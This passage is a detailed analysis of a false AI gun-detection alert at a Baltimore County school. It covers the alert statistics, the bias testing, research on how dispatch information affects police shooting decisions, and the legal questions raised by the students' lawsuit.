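The Kenwood alert probably counts among the more than 99%, because the reviewers had canceled it and it required no police notification. The inspector general's percentage therefore does not measure how often armed officers came to a school because of an alert. To find that out, a district would have to match its alerts against police dispatch records.

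### The counts that would settle the dispute

| Count, November 2023 to November 2025 | Figure in news accounts |
|---|---|
| Objects the software flagged | No total; Omnilert's monitoring dismissed 96% |
| Alerts forwarded to the district | "Thousands" |
| Alerts that required police notification | Fewer than 1% |
| Alerts after which police came | No total; Kenwood and Parkville are two |
| Alerts about real guns, with officers' guns counted separately | None |
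| Alerts about replicas | None |
| Real guns visible on a monitored camera but not reported | None |

Counting all forwarded alerts, and how many of them were about real guns, would settle the argument over the 99% figure. Sorting the rest into replicas and harmless objects would show how many of those the district was glad to receive.

Missed guns are harder to count, partly because the company's reviewers may have dismissed some. If one in 1,000 of the 9,600 dismissed objects was a real gun, the reviewers missed about ten guns, while fewer than four alerts led to a police call. An auditor could check a random sample of the dismissed images, but it would have to be large. Finding no gun in 3,000 images would establish with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 1,000, so the reviewers could still have missed about ten guns. Lowering that limit to about one missed gun per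 10,000 flagged objects would take roughly 30,000 images.

The software may also have missed some guns. To check, the district could start with weapons that people found in other ways. In a separate incident at Parkville, a student fled the building and officers found an unloaded gun, WMAR-2 News reported. Ground News' *Baltimore County High School briefly locked down after student found with gun* summarizes what appears to be the same case, in which staff checking a smell of marijuana suspected that a student had a weapon. The student may have kept the gun hidden throughout, so this isn't evidence that the software missed it. Someone would have to search the recordings for a moment when the gun was visible.

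### The number of alerts and what they cost

The Baltimore Banner reported that staff had received "thousands" of alerts since the district bought the technology in 2023. The table gives rough estimates for assumed totals of 2,000 and 9,000 alerts over two years, spread evenly over the county's 165 schools. The estimates use the $560,000 a year that the county allocates for Omnilert's monitoring.

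| | 2,000 alerts | 9,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Objects flagged by the software | 50,000 | 225,000 |
| Alerts per day for the whole district | 3 | 12 |
| Alerts per school per year | 6 | 27 |
| Alerts requiring police notification, in total | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 90 |
| Monitoring cost per alert | $560 | $124 |
| Monitoring cost per police notification | More than $56,000 | More than $12,400 |

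A central safety office can manage even 12 alerts a day. A principal would receive one every two weeks to two months, and someone would cancel nearly all of them. At that rate, alerts could become routine, yet a principal might still forget the procedure between them.

Matthews put the monitoring cost at about $5.09 per student a year. Whether this is good value depends mostly on how many of the police notifications concerned real guns, and the news accounts do not include that number.

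Sources differ on the contract's price and length. *Safer Schools* (2023), a post on the Maryland Association of Counties' blog, Conduit Street, reported that the school board approved $2.66 million in August 2023 for a contract through May 2027, about three years and nine months later. The Banner described a three-year, $2.6 million contract ending in 2027. The difference in price is probably rounding, and the contract may have started some months after the vote. It is unclear whether the total includes the $560,000 a year. If it does, four annual payments would come to $2.24 million, so most of the money would go to the monitoring service that approved the picture of Allen.

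The camera counts also disagree. The Baltimore Banner reported 7,000 cameras in October 2025 and the inspector general's count of 9,500 a month later. The district may have added cameras, or it may have been using an old number. Or the inspector general may have counted every school camera while the district counted only those connected to Omnilert. In that case, the software would not be monitoring about a quarter of the cameras, and it would miss a gun that appeared only on one of those. But when the Banner reported the later figure, it said that the technology searches all of the school cameras, which counts against this explanation.

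### What the inspector general concluded about bias

The inspector general had received complaints that the software "targets disadvantaged students and students of color more than other students". Allen and the three friends who were with him are Black. Investigators concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias". According to The Banner, they reasoned that the software doesn't factor in race or gender and focuses solely on a moving object. The district had made a similar argument in its October statement, reprinted in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*: "all alerts are based on objects, not individuals".

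In their account of the Kenwood detection, the investigators wrote that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand. Omnilert says its software locates a human body before it searches for a gun nearby. The image it analyzes therefore includes the person's skin, clothes and posture, even if the image has no label for race.

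It is also hard to tell from the image alone what triggered a detection, because a neural network produces a score without reasons. The investigators called the item in Allen's hand "unidentified", but WMAR-2 News reported that several officers who examined the alert image at the scene concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. Engineers could test the inspector general's explanation by running the detector on copies of the image with the bag removed, the hand lowered or the reflection dimmed, and comparing the scores. They could also test for one form of racial bias by changing only the skin color.

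Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, rejected the finding. He told WMAR that a white woman walking her dog onto the school grounds would not set off a false alarm, but he thought a Black person doing the same would. He told The Banner that he was especially skeptical of using the technology on dark-skinned people. He also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white.

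WMAR reported that Davis thinks the system is designed to pick out Black people. The inspector general's reasoning is a fair answer to that claim, since the system has no race input and one designed for that purpose probably would. But it does little to rule out the possibility that the software makes more mistakes about Black students without anyone intending it.

### How error rates could differ without a race input

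If most of the hands in a detector's training pictures were light-skinned, it would have had fewer examples to learn from of the edge between a dark object and a dark hand. It might then merge a phone and the fingers holding it into one shape that resembles a pistol. It might also miss a black pistol in a dark hand, since detectors tend to perform worse in low contrast. Black students would face more police responses because of the first error and get less protection because of the second. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which error is more common, or whether either occurs in Omnilert's software.

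Students who spend more time in front of the cameras are likely to have more false alerts, even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone. A student who waits outside for 20 minutes after practice every evening is in view ten times as long as one who leaves after two minutes and, all else being equal, has ten times the risk of a false detection there. If Black students wait longer for rides, or attend schools with more cameras, they will have more false alerts per student.

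Racial disparities could also arise from which schools buy the software. Baltimore County put it in every school, but many districts have none. If districts with more Black students bought it more often, Black students nationally would be exposed to more false alerts.

People then decide what to do with each image, and small differences in their decisions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software falsely flags 10,000 objects held by white students and 10,000 held by Black students. Company reviewers forward 4% of the first group and 5% of the second, and the district calls the police for 1% and 1.5% of the alerts it receives:

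10,000 × 4% × 1% = 4 police calls about white students

10,000 × 5% × 1.5% = 7.5 police calls about Black students

The software made the same number of mistakes about each group, but the police received almost twice as many calls about Black students. Officers' decisions could widen the gap. Davis's question about the principal also concerns a human decision, so facts about the software's design can't answer it. The principal decided to contact the resource officer, and there is no public evidence that race influenced her.

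### Testing for unequal error rates

A staged test would be the most direct way to check the detector for racial bias. People with a range of skin tones would hold the same phones, snack bags and replica guns in the same poses, with the same cameras and lighting. Testers would then check whether the rates of false alarms and missed replicas differed by skin tone.

Such a test has to be fairly large. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of harmless objects for one group and 10% for another, the test would need about 430 trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trials would also need to include many different people, because repeated pictures of the same few hands would be weak evidence of how the software performs on other people's.

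A staged test doesn't measure what happens on an ordinary school day. For that, an auditor could take a random sample of the county's false detections, record the apparent race of the person in each image, and compare the result with the people who normally appear on the cameras. Suppose that Black students made up 40% of the time that people spent in view but 60% of the false detections:

(60 ÷ 40) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 2.25

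The software would be falsely flagging Black students at 2.25 times the rate of everyone else. Comparing false detections with enrollment instead would show how they affect students overall, but would mix the detector's errors with differences in how long students are on camera. Repeating the comparison for forwarded alerts, police calls and police stops would show where any gap arose. The county should have enough data for the early stages, since even 2,000 forwarded alerts imply about 50,000 flagged objects. Police calls and stops are probably too few for a reliable comparison.

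The Kenwood case alone can't show whether error rates differ by race, because a single false alert about a Black student is consistent with both equal and very unequal rates. News accounts of the inspector general's report describe only the argument from the software's design, not a comparison of error rates between groups. If investigators made no such comparison, they could not have detected unequal error rates, and the finding of "no evidence of bias" is little evidence that the software is unbiased.

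Omnilert or one of its customers may have run a test. In *Omnilert Information Request*, Murphy (2023) asked Baltimore County Public Schools in August 2023 for any validation studies of the software, including any that tested for biased results. The district eventually released records, but the public page for the request does not indicate whether they include such a study. The students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommend that districts examine the risk of racial bias before buying a system and monitor its errors afterwards. To monitor for bias, a district would need to record who was in the picture when the software made a mistake, including mistakes the company's reviewers dismissed.

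## How word of a gun changes what police officers do

Officers who respond to a false alert usually know only what a dispatcher has told them. Experiments with working police officers suggest that being told a person is "holding a gun" makes them much more likely to shoot that person when there is no gun. An officer can follow training and still make this mistake, because the training doesn't give officers a way to tell that the report is false.

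### Taylor's experiment with dispatch messages

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, ran a randomized experiment with 306 active officers for *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). The officers came from 18 agencies in two states and averaged 11 years on the job, and most were male patrol officers, according to Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*. Each stood alone in front of a blank screen with a laser training pistol and heard a recorded call about a possible trespass, in which an unfamiliar white man was walking around a house in a residential neighborhood, "peering in the windows".

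A control group of about 100 officers heard nothing more. While supposedly on their way, half of the others heard an update that the man "appears to be holding a gun", and half heard that he "appears to be talking on a cell phone". The screen then showed a man facing them with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand. About half of the officers saw him point a phone at them, as if to film them, and the rest saw him point a handgun.

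| Update before arrival | Shot the man with the phone | Shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

The false report of a gun more than doubled the rate of mistaken shootings. Each figure for the man with the phone comes from only about 50 officers, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.6, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

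Taylor attributed the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief and overlook what doesn't. In his university's press release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), he rejected the idea that officers always put their own safety first. He said they "tended to err on the side of not making an error", and used the dispatcher's information to interpret an ambiguous movement. Another result supports this explanation. Among officers who expected a phone and faced one, 94% did not shoot, even though the man's hand moved just as fast.

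Officers who expected a phone and saw a gun also fired every time. Taylor noticed that they fired much later than the others, although he described this as an informal observation. Wrongly telling officers that someone has no gun is therefore dangerous too, because in a real attack someone could die during the delay.

### From the simulator to a schoolyard

The 62% figure does not measure the chance that an officer will shoot a student after a false alert. Taylor's volunteers were holding pistols in a firearms simulator and probably expected some of the people on screen to be armed. The man in the scenario was an adult prowling around a house, and he thrust an object at them, which most people never do when police stop them. Allen said that several officers pointed guns at him at Kenwood, but nobody fired.

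The comparison between the groups probably carries over better than the percentages. Among officers who face this kind of sudden movement, the share of mistaken shootings that the false report accounts for is:

(62 − 28) ÷ 62 = 55%

If the real rates were a hundredth of those in the simulator but the ratio held, the false report would still account for about 55% of the mistaken shootings. Taylor cited real shootings of this kind. An officer killed a man with a pen after a report of a knife, and police who had heard that an elderly man was "brandishing a revolver" killed him when he pulled a wooden crucifix from his pocket.

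A schoolyard differs from Taylor's scene in ways that could raise or lower the risk. Officers may hesitate more when they can see they are facing a teenager, and they may have a patrol car to stand behind. But a student is very likely to have a phone in his hand or pocket, and might reach for it to call a parent or film the police. Officers who think they are confronting a school shooter have a strong reason not to wait.

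Some experiments have not found an effect from advance information. Mitchell and Flin reported in 2007 that whether officers received a threatening or a neutral briefing before a firearms exercise made no significant difference to their decisions to shoot. A virtual-reality trial with 77 volunteers, about half of them in law enforcement, also found no significant effect from a dispatch message. Taylor's trial was larger than the virtual-reality one, and his message named the object in the man's hand rather than giving only a general warning of danger.

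### When a warning helps and when it misleads

In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac found a smaller effect with a much simpler test. They asked 51 officers and 102 students to look at pictures of men holding guns or harmless objects and press "shoot" or "don't shoot" within 0.65 seconds. Before half of the pictures, the participants got a message that the man was armed. The message was right 75% of the time, and they knew it would sometimes be wrong.

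Across officers and students, participants wrongly chose "shoot" for 20.2% of unarmed men after a false warning, compared with 14.7% when there was no weapon warning. Correct warnings reduced the share of armed men for whom participants wrongly chose "don't shoot" from 22.0% to 15.9%. In *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes*, a column for emergency dispatchers, Frayne and Clawson (2023) took the results as support for the standard practice of telling officers about weapons in advance.

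That practice makes sense when most reports of guns are right. Camera alerts may be right much less often, and an officer who hears "man with a gun" has no way to tell which kind of report it is. The difference can be large. Imagine that a person with a gun is ten times as likely as an unarmed person to make a particular hand movement. The officer should multiply the odds of a gun by ten after seeing it:

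If three reports in four are right: 3 to 1 × 10 = 30 to 1, or a 97% chance of a gun

If one report in 100 is right: 1 to 99 × 10 = 10 to 99, or a 9% chance of a gun

The factor of ten is made up, but the calculation shows why the same movement can be much stronger evidence of a gun on one call than on another. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded required police notification. The school's reviewers are supposed to screen out the rest. At Kenwood, an alert bypassed them, and an officer who receives such an alert has no reason to discount it.

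Johnson and colleagues also noted that a report of a gun raises a call's priority, and that callers sometimes invent a weapon to get the police to come faster. Using The Guardian's database of police shootings, they roughly estimated that in 55% of cases officers had received information beforehand about whether the person was armed. This doesn't mean the information caused those shootings, because many of the people were armed and officers would expect to be told so.

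### Keeping the gun lowered

Taylor also tested a change officers could make after receiving bad information. *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* describes a randomized simulator experiment with 313 active officers, who held their weapons in different positions. In the "low ready" position, an officer has drawn the gun but points it below the person.

A dispatcher had again said that the person appeared to be armed. Wyoming Public Media (2020) reported that lowering the muzzle cut mistaken shootings of a person with a phone from 64% to 30%. Lowering it added 0.11 seconds to the officers' response, which Taylor called "almost an insignificant amount of time". The 30% rate is close to the 28% rate in his earlier experiment among officers who had heard nothing about a gun. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the similar rates suggest that an officer's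 stance could offset much of the effect of a false report. Taylor cautioned that the officers were in a controlled setting without the distractions of a real call.

A lowered gun might help for at least two reasons. A gun held at eye level can block an officer's view of the other person's hands, and *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links accurate decisions to looking in the right place. In one of those studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed person increased the share of their gaze on the object in the person's hand from 18% to 71%. Holding a gun may also affect what people think they see. In *Gun-Toting Increases Bias to See Guns Toted*, Intagliata described an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to think someone else had one.

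A police department could adopt the low ready position for camera alerts without waiting for better software. Doing so would reduce the risk of a mistaken shooting, but a student would still have several armed officers shouting at him.

### What happened to the callers' doubts: Tamir Rice and John Crawford III

Two police killings in Ohio in 2014 followed 911 calls about guns that were not conventional firearms. In November, a caller reported a person with a pistol in a Cleveland park. The caller said that the gun was "probably fake" and that the person was "probably a juvenile", but neither remark reached the officers. According to Johnson and colleagues, the officers heard about a "Black male sitting on the swings" who was pointing a gun at people. An officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving.

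The caller's doubts would have given the officers a reason to stop farther away and speak to Rice from behind cover, even without proving that the gun was a toy. Doing so would have done little harm if the gun had been real and nobody was firing. Someone shortening a call for the radio will naturally keep the location and the weapon but can easily drop the word "probably."

In the other case, the 911 call itself was wrong, so even a dispatcher who repeated it exactly would have misled the officers. In August, a shopper at a Walmart in Beavercreek told 911 that a man was pointing a gun at people. The man was John Crawford III, aged 22, who had picked up an air rifle from a store shelf. Police shot him shortly after they entered the store. The caller later told The Guardian that Crawford had never shouldered the rifle and pointed it at anyone.

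Camera alerts can fail in both ways. A company reviewer who mistakes a clarinet for a rifle resembles the caller in the Crawford case. A reviewer who sends an alert despite some doubt resembles the caller in the Rice case, but may have nowhere to record that doubt. Reviewers at ZeroEyes have to use the same "dispatch" button whether they slightly suspect a gun or are nearly certain of one.

Gun detection software has an advantage over a phone call because it can send the picture itself. In the Rice case, a clear photograph might have shown a dispatcher that the person on the swings was a child. But the picture doesn't help if officers set out with only a few words, such as the report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" at Kenwood.

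### Do officers make this mistake more often with Black people?

The dispatcher in Taylor's study described a white man, so a false report can mislead officers even when suspects' race does not differ. Other researchers have found conflicting results on whether people more often mistake a harmless object for a gun when a Black person is holding it.

In many of these experiments, as in Johnson and colleagues' work, participants look at pictures and press one of two buttons. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, students and community volunteers who had 0.63 seconds to respond were more likely to shoot unarmed Black targets than unarmed white ones. With 0.85 seconds, the bias tended to appear in how fast they answered instead, apparently because the extra time let many of them correct themselves.

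Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* described psychologists Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin's analysis of 42 such studies. Participants were quicker to shoot armed Black targets and slower to decide against shooting unarmed ones. The differences were small, at 0.13 and 0.11 standard deviations, according to the abstract published by ANG Newswire (2015).

Results from police officers are less consistent. In *The Consequences of Race for Police Officers' Responses to Criminal Suspects*, officers in a computer simulation at first mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white suspects. The difference disappeared after extensive practice in which race was unrelated to whether a suspect was armed. Johnson and colleagues found no significant racial bias in the errors of officers or students when both groups received information about the target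 in advance.

James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, found a strong difference in the opposite direction. They tested 80 patrol officers in Spokane, Washington, with life-size videos and modified handguns. Officers shot unarmed white suspects in 54 of 387 scenarios, or 14%, and unarmed Black suspects in two of 274, or less than 1%. They also took about 0.2 seconds longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white suspects. Yet 96% of the officers associated Black faces with weapons on a separate test of unconscious bias, in which they pressed buttons to sort pictures of faces and objects.

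James and colleagues described the difference in mistaken shootings as a little over threefold, but their own counts imply a much bigger gap:

(54 ÷ 333) ÷ (2 ÷ 272) = 22

The odds of a mistaken shooting were 22 times as high for white suspects. The researchers' statistical method produces logarithms of odds, so they may have reported the natural logarithm of 22, which is 3.1, by mistake.

The choice of videos may have contributed to the surprisingly large 22-fold gap. Each officer saw at most seven harmless scenarios with white suspects and five with Black suspects, so one or two unusually alarming videos could have greatly affected the result. James and colleagues said they had matched the scenarios closely. They thought the most likely explanation was that officers feared the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person. They considered it unlikely that officers were trying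 to look unbiased for the researchers, but could not rule it out.

In a much larger simulator experiment, 659 Milwaukee officers were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic (*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (2025)). In a critique he wrote with ChatGPT, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack put the difference at a factor of about 1.5, with a plausible range from 1.0 to 2.0 (Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025)).

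Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues reported in *Supplemental Materials for Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions* that officers in the Milwaukee experiment reached for their guns equally often, and equally soon, for Black and white suspects. The difference between the two groups of suspects arose after the object came into view. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and they acknowledged that differences in how the actors behaved might partly explain it. Schimmack criticized the team, writing that it had collected the data in 2017 but that two members did not mention the data in 2019 articles that played down racial disparities in police shootings. One of those articles has since been retracted.

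The Milwaukee result is the most worrying for students like those at Kenwood, who were Black and, by their own account, cooperative. It comes from the largest group of officers and concerns unarmed people who are not aggressive. But most of its scenarios began with a traffic stop, a suspected theft or a similar call, with no report of a gun. A report of a gun could widen the racial difference, or it could affect officers so strongly that race makes little difference. An experiment set in a school that varied both the suspect's race and the dispatcher's message would be much more informative about false alerts.

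### How a police stop may affect a student afterwards

Most mistaken dispatches end without a shot, so lasting distress is probably a more common harm than a gunshot wound. Most research on young people and the police is about street stops. In *Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men* (2014), Geller, Fagan and colleagues surveyed 1,261 men aged 18 to 26 in New York City. Those who reported more police contact also reported more symptoms of trauma and anxiety, particularly when the encounters were intrusive.

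This is a correlation. The survey asked about stops and symptoms at the same time, and men who had more contact with the police may also have lived in more violent neighborhoods. In a 2019 study, Del Toro and colleagues followed mostly Black and Latino boys in ninth and tenth grade. Boys whom the police had stopped reported more delinquent behavior 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier delinquency. Psychological distress explained part of the connection. Because the stops came before the behavior, it is more plausible that they did harm, although some unmeasured problem could have led to both.

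The best causal evidence is on how policing affects schooling. In *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth* (2019), Legewie and Fagan used records of more than 250,000 New York City students aged 9 to 15. Police surges began at different times in different neighborhoods, so the researchers could compare changes in test scores where a surge had begun with changes elsewhere. Scores fell for African American boys, and the effect grew with age. There was no discernible effect on African American girls or Hispanic students.

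That comparison rules out many explanations based on lasting differences between neighborhoods, but it measures the effect of sustained heavy policing. A single stop at gunpoint is briefer and may be far more frightening. About a month after the stop, Allen was in therapy and avoiding the place where it happened. This is consistent with the research on trauma, but one case can't show how often other students would react the same way.

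### Has an AI alert led to an injury or a death?

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly documented death or gunshot injury from an AI gun alert at a school. News accounts of the mistaken dispatches at Kenwood, Parkville and Lawton Chiles describe no physical injuries. The Kenwood complaint, as Matthews summarized it, does not allege that anyone fired. The death and the gunshot injury at Antioch High School involved a gun that the software had failed to report.

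A police shooting of a student after a false alert would almost certainly have made national news, so the lack of any known death is fairly good evidence that none has occurred. Smaller injuries, such as a wrist sprained by handcuffs or a bruise from a fall during a lockdown, might never appear in a public record.

The lack of shootings so far is limited evidence about the risk of the next dispatch. If n mistaken dispatches have led to no shootings, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of shootings per mistaken dispatch is below about 3 ÷ n. After 100 mistaken dispatches, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Nobody has published a national count of mistaken dispatches, so even this rough limit cannot be calculated.

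## When an AI alert can justify a police stop: the Kenwood students' lawsuit

A police stop based on a false report can still be legal if the officers had good enough reason for it at the time. There is little law on how far an alert from a gun-detecting camera can justify a stop. The four students whom police handcuffed at Kenwood raised that question in Allen v. Omnilert, which they filed in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County, Maryland, on November 17, 2026.

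### The parties and their claims

Taki Allen, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III are suing Omnilert, Baltimore County, the county's Board of Education, and individual school and police officials, including the principal, Catherine Smith (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). No court has tested their allegations.

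The students are suing under section 1983, the Maryland Declaration of Rights and Maryland common law, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Guardian. Section 1983 is a federal statute that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. The students invoke the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures, which the Fourteenth Amendment extends to state and local government. The Maryland Declaration of Rights contains similar protections. The common-law claims include negligence and gross negligence, which is roughly a reckless disregard for other people's safety. Matthews also claims false imprisonment, which means holding someone without legal authority.

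The Constitution mainly restrains government, so it is a poor basis for suing a private company. The students' lawyers accuse Omnilert of negligence. The defenses in this table are predictions, since the defendants have not yet presented any.

| Defendant | What the students allege | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Police officers | They stopped and searched the students unlawfully | They reasonably relied on a report of a weapon |
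| Baltimore County | It lacked procedures to stop a response to a canceled alert | One breakdown does not prove an unlawful policy |
| Board of Education | It used the system without adequate safeguards | Its reviewers followed a written procedure and canceled the alert |
| Principal Smith | She passed on the alert without checking whether it was still active | She missed a message and did not order a stop |
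| Omnilert | Its software and its reviewers mistook a bag of chips for a gun | Other people decided to send the police |

According to Bot Mutiny, Omnilert apologized to the students and their families in a statement to The Baltimore Banner and said it was studying the complaint. According to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), company spokesman Blake Mitchell separately said Omnilert could not comment on lawsuits, and county police and school officials also declined to comment. By early December, no defendant was publicly known to have answered the complaint in court. That is unsurprising, because Maryland gives defendants at least 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. The defendants could ask to move the case to federal court, since it includes federal claims.

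### How much suspicion a stop requires

Police can briefly stop someone on less evidence than they need for an arrest. In Terry v. Ohio (1968), the Supreme Court allowed a stop when an officer can point to specific facts that make it reasonable to suspect a crime, a standard called reasonable suspicion. The officer may also pat the person down for weapons if there is reason to think the person is armed and dangerous. The Court has never put a number on reasonable suspicion, but has said that it requires considerably less than a 50% likelihood of wrongdoing.

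A report of a gun does not automatically meet the standard. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a bus stop with a gun. Officers frisked the three young Black men they found there, and the one in a plaid shirt, a 15-year-old, had a gun. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful, because the officers knew nothing about the caller and had seen nothing suspicious themselves. Accurately describing a person anyone could see did not show that the caller knew about a hidden gun. The justices also declined to create an exception for reports of firearms.

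The Court's ruling left open whether officials could search people for weapons on weaker information in places where people have less privacy, such as schools, which helps the officers at Kenwood. The county can argue that this applies to school grounds even at 7:20 in the evening. The students can reply that the Court's leading case on school searches, New Jersey v. T.L.O., concerned school staff searching a student's purse, not several armed patrol officers arriving from outside, and that even the staff needed reasonable grounds.

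### Is a camera alert like an anonymous tip?

A camera alert is in some respects better evidence than the phone call in J.L. It includes a picture, so an officer can check the claim instead of trusting a stranger. The alert is also for a gun supposedly in plain view, and carrying a gun on the grounds of a Maryland public school is generally a crime, so a reliable alert would be evidence of an offense.

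The report to the Kenwood officers also wasn't anonymous, since Parker and Pryce described it as a tip from school administrators. Courts trust named sources more because police can question them later and hold them responsible for lying. But Smith had seen Omnilert's picture and apparently hadn't seen the students or a gun in person, so her honesty didn't make the picture more reliable.

A court's assessment of the software's reliability depends on which number it uses. The students' lawyers allege that Omnilert's software reported "a 90% probability of a gun being on campus". If that were literally true, police would have had more than enough grounds for a stop. But fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district required police notification, so a judge who took the score at face value could greatly overestimate the software's reliability.

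This allegation could help the students because it suggests that Omnilert overstated its certainty. It could also help the officers if they saw the score, since they could cite it as a reason for believing the report. News accounts of the complaint do not suggest that they saw it.

The closest rulings on machine alerts concern gunshot sensors, which use microphones to detect and locate shots. In United States v. Rickmon, a federal appeals court ruled two to one in 2020 that a 2018 police stop in Peoria, Illinois, was lawful. The company ShotSpotter had reported gunfire, and an officer arrived about five minutes later and saw a single car leaving the area. He stopped it and found that a passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had been shot in the leg. Police also found a handgun in the car. The court relied on the alert together with 911 calls about the shots, the short time since the shots, the car's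 location and the lack of other traffic. The dissenting judge objected that being near a shooting did not make the people in the car suspects.

Wisconsin's highest court upheld another such stop in State v. Nimmer in 2022. Officers reached the location of a ShotSpotter alert within about a minute and found only one person there. When he noticed them, he walked away faster and reached toward his left side.

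In both cases, the alert directed officers to a place, and other facts then connected a particular person to the gunfire. A camera alert can be stronger evidence because it shows the suspect. But according to Simpson's summary of the complaint, four boys at Kenwood were talking and eating chips, and they raised their hands when the police ran toward them. If the complaint is accurate, the alert was the only evidence of a gun.

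### Relying on a colleague, and warrants that courts had withdrawn

Patrol officers seldom investigate a report before responding to it, and the law does not require them to. In United States v. Hensley (1985), police in Kentucky stopped a man because a department in Ohio had circulated a flyer saying he was wanted for questioning about a robbery. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because the Ohio department had reasonable suspicion. Without that suspicion, the stop would have violated the Fourth Amendment, although the Kentucky officers might have had a good-faith defense if the man had sued them.

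Under Hensley, whether the stop was lawful depends on what the people who asked for it knew. The information the officers had may still protect them individually from paying damages. The Baltimore County police tend to combine these two questions when they say that their officers acted properly on the information they had.

Courts have also considered arrests on canceled warrants that still appeared active. In Arizona v. Evans (1995), a Phoenix police computer showed a warrant that a court had withdrawn 17 days earlier. Officers arrested Isaac Evans on it and found marijuana. In Herring v. United States (2009), an Alabama officer asked whether Bennie Herring was wanted, and a neighboring county's database listed a warrant that a court had recalled five months earlier. A clerk discovered the mistake within about 15 minutes and called to warn the officers, but they had already arrested Herring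 and found drugs and a pistol.

Evans and Herring both lost in the Supreme Court, but their losses don't settle the Kenwood case in favor of the police. Both were criminal defendants who wanted courts to exclude the evidence against them. Excluding evidence can free a guilty person, so the Court does it only when that would deter police misconduct. It decided that exclusion would do too little to deter a court clerk's error in Evans or an isolated, negligent police error in Herring. In Herring, it assumed that the arrest had violated the Fourth Amendment.

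The Kenwood students had no gun, so there is no evidence to exclude. They want money for their injuries and a court order to prevent more. A ruling that courts may use evidence from a mistaken search does not establish that the search was lawful or that its victims must go without compensation. The students can also argue that their facts differ, because a warrant starts with a judge's decision that there is enough evidence for an arrest, while Omnilert's alert came from software and a company reviewer and had been rejected by the officials responsible for judging it.

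Herring also helps the students somewhat, because the majority suggested that the result might be different if the police had been reckless in maintaining their records or if errors were routine. The students' lawyers allege that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. Matthews reported that the inspector general found that weaknesses in school procedures let canceled alerts reach the police as possible active threats.

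### Was it lawful to stop Allen?

A canceled alert is weaker evidence than an alert that nobody has reviewed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forwarded alert in 100 shows a real gun. The district's reviewers cancel 95% of the false alerts and mistakenly cancel 1% of the real ones. After their decision, the odds of a gun would be:

Validated: 1 to 99 × (99% ÷ 5%) = 1 to 5, or about a 17% chance

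Canceled: 1 to 99 × (1% ÷ 95%) = 1 to 9,405, or about a 0.01% chance

A court might find that a 17% chance of a student carrying a gun on school grounds justified a short, careful stop, but no court would find that a one-in-9,000 chance did. If judges count the reviewers' decision as part of what the police knew, the stop of Allen was almost certainly unlawful.

One of the three people who canceled the alert was a police sergeant, according to the complaint, but the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. In United States v. Massenburg (2011), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, ruled that police can't create suspicion by combining facts that different officers knew but never shared. The county could argue that the reverse should also hold, so the sergeant's unshared knowledge should not undo suspicion that other officers reasonably had.

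The school resource officer, a police officer, then becomes the most important witness. The complaint says the officer received a report from a named principal and a screenshot that seemed to support it. The Fourth Amendment permits reasonable mistakes of fact. If the screenshot appeared to show a boy holding a pistol, and nothing on it showed that the alert had been canceled, the county has a respectable argument that asking for a stop was reasonable.

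The students have two good replies. First, the picture may not have been convincing, since the reviewers rejected the alert within two minutes and several officers at the scene later thought the object looked more like a bag. Second, the resource officer could have called the safety office. Police do not normally have to rule out every innocent explanation before acting, but checking would have taken perhaps a minute, and nobody had reported shots or threats.

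Some of the officers' alleged remarks may also matter. According to Raw Story's account of the complaint, one told the students after the search that "AI is not the best", and another muttered "stupid AI cameras". If the officers had formed that opinion from earlier alerts, it is harder to argue that they reasonably trusted this one. But they may just have been annoyed that a bag of chips had led them to point guns at teenagers.

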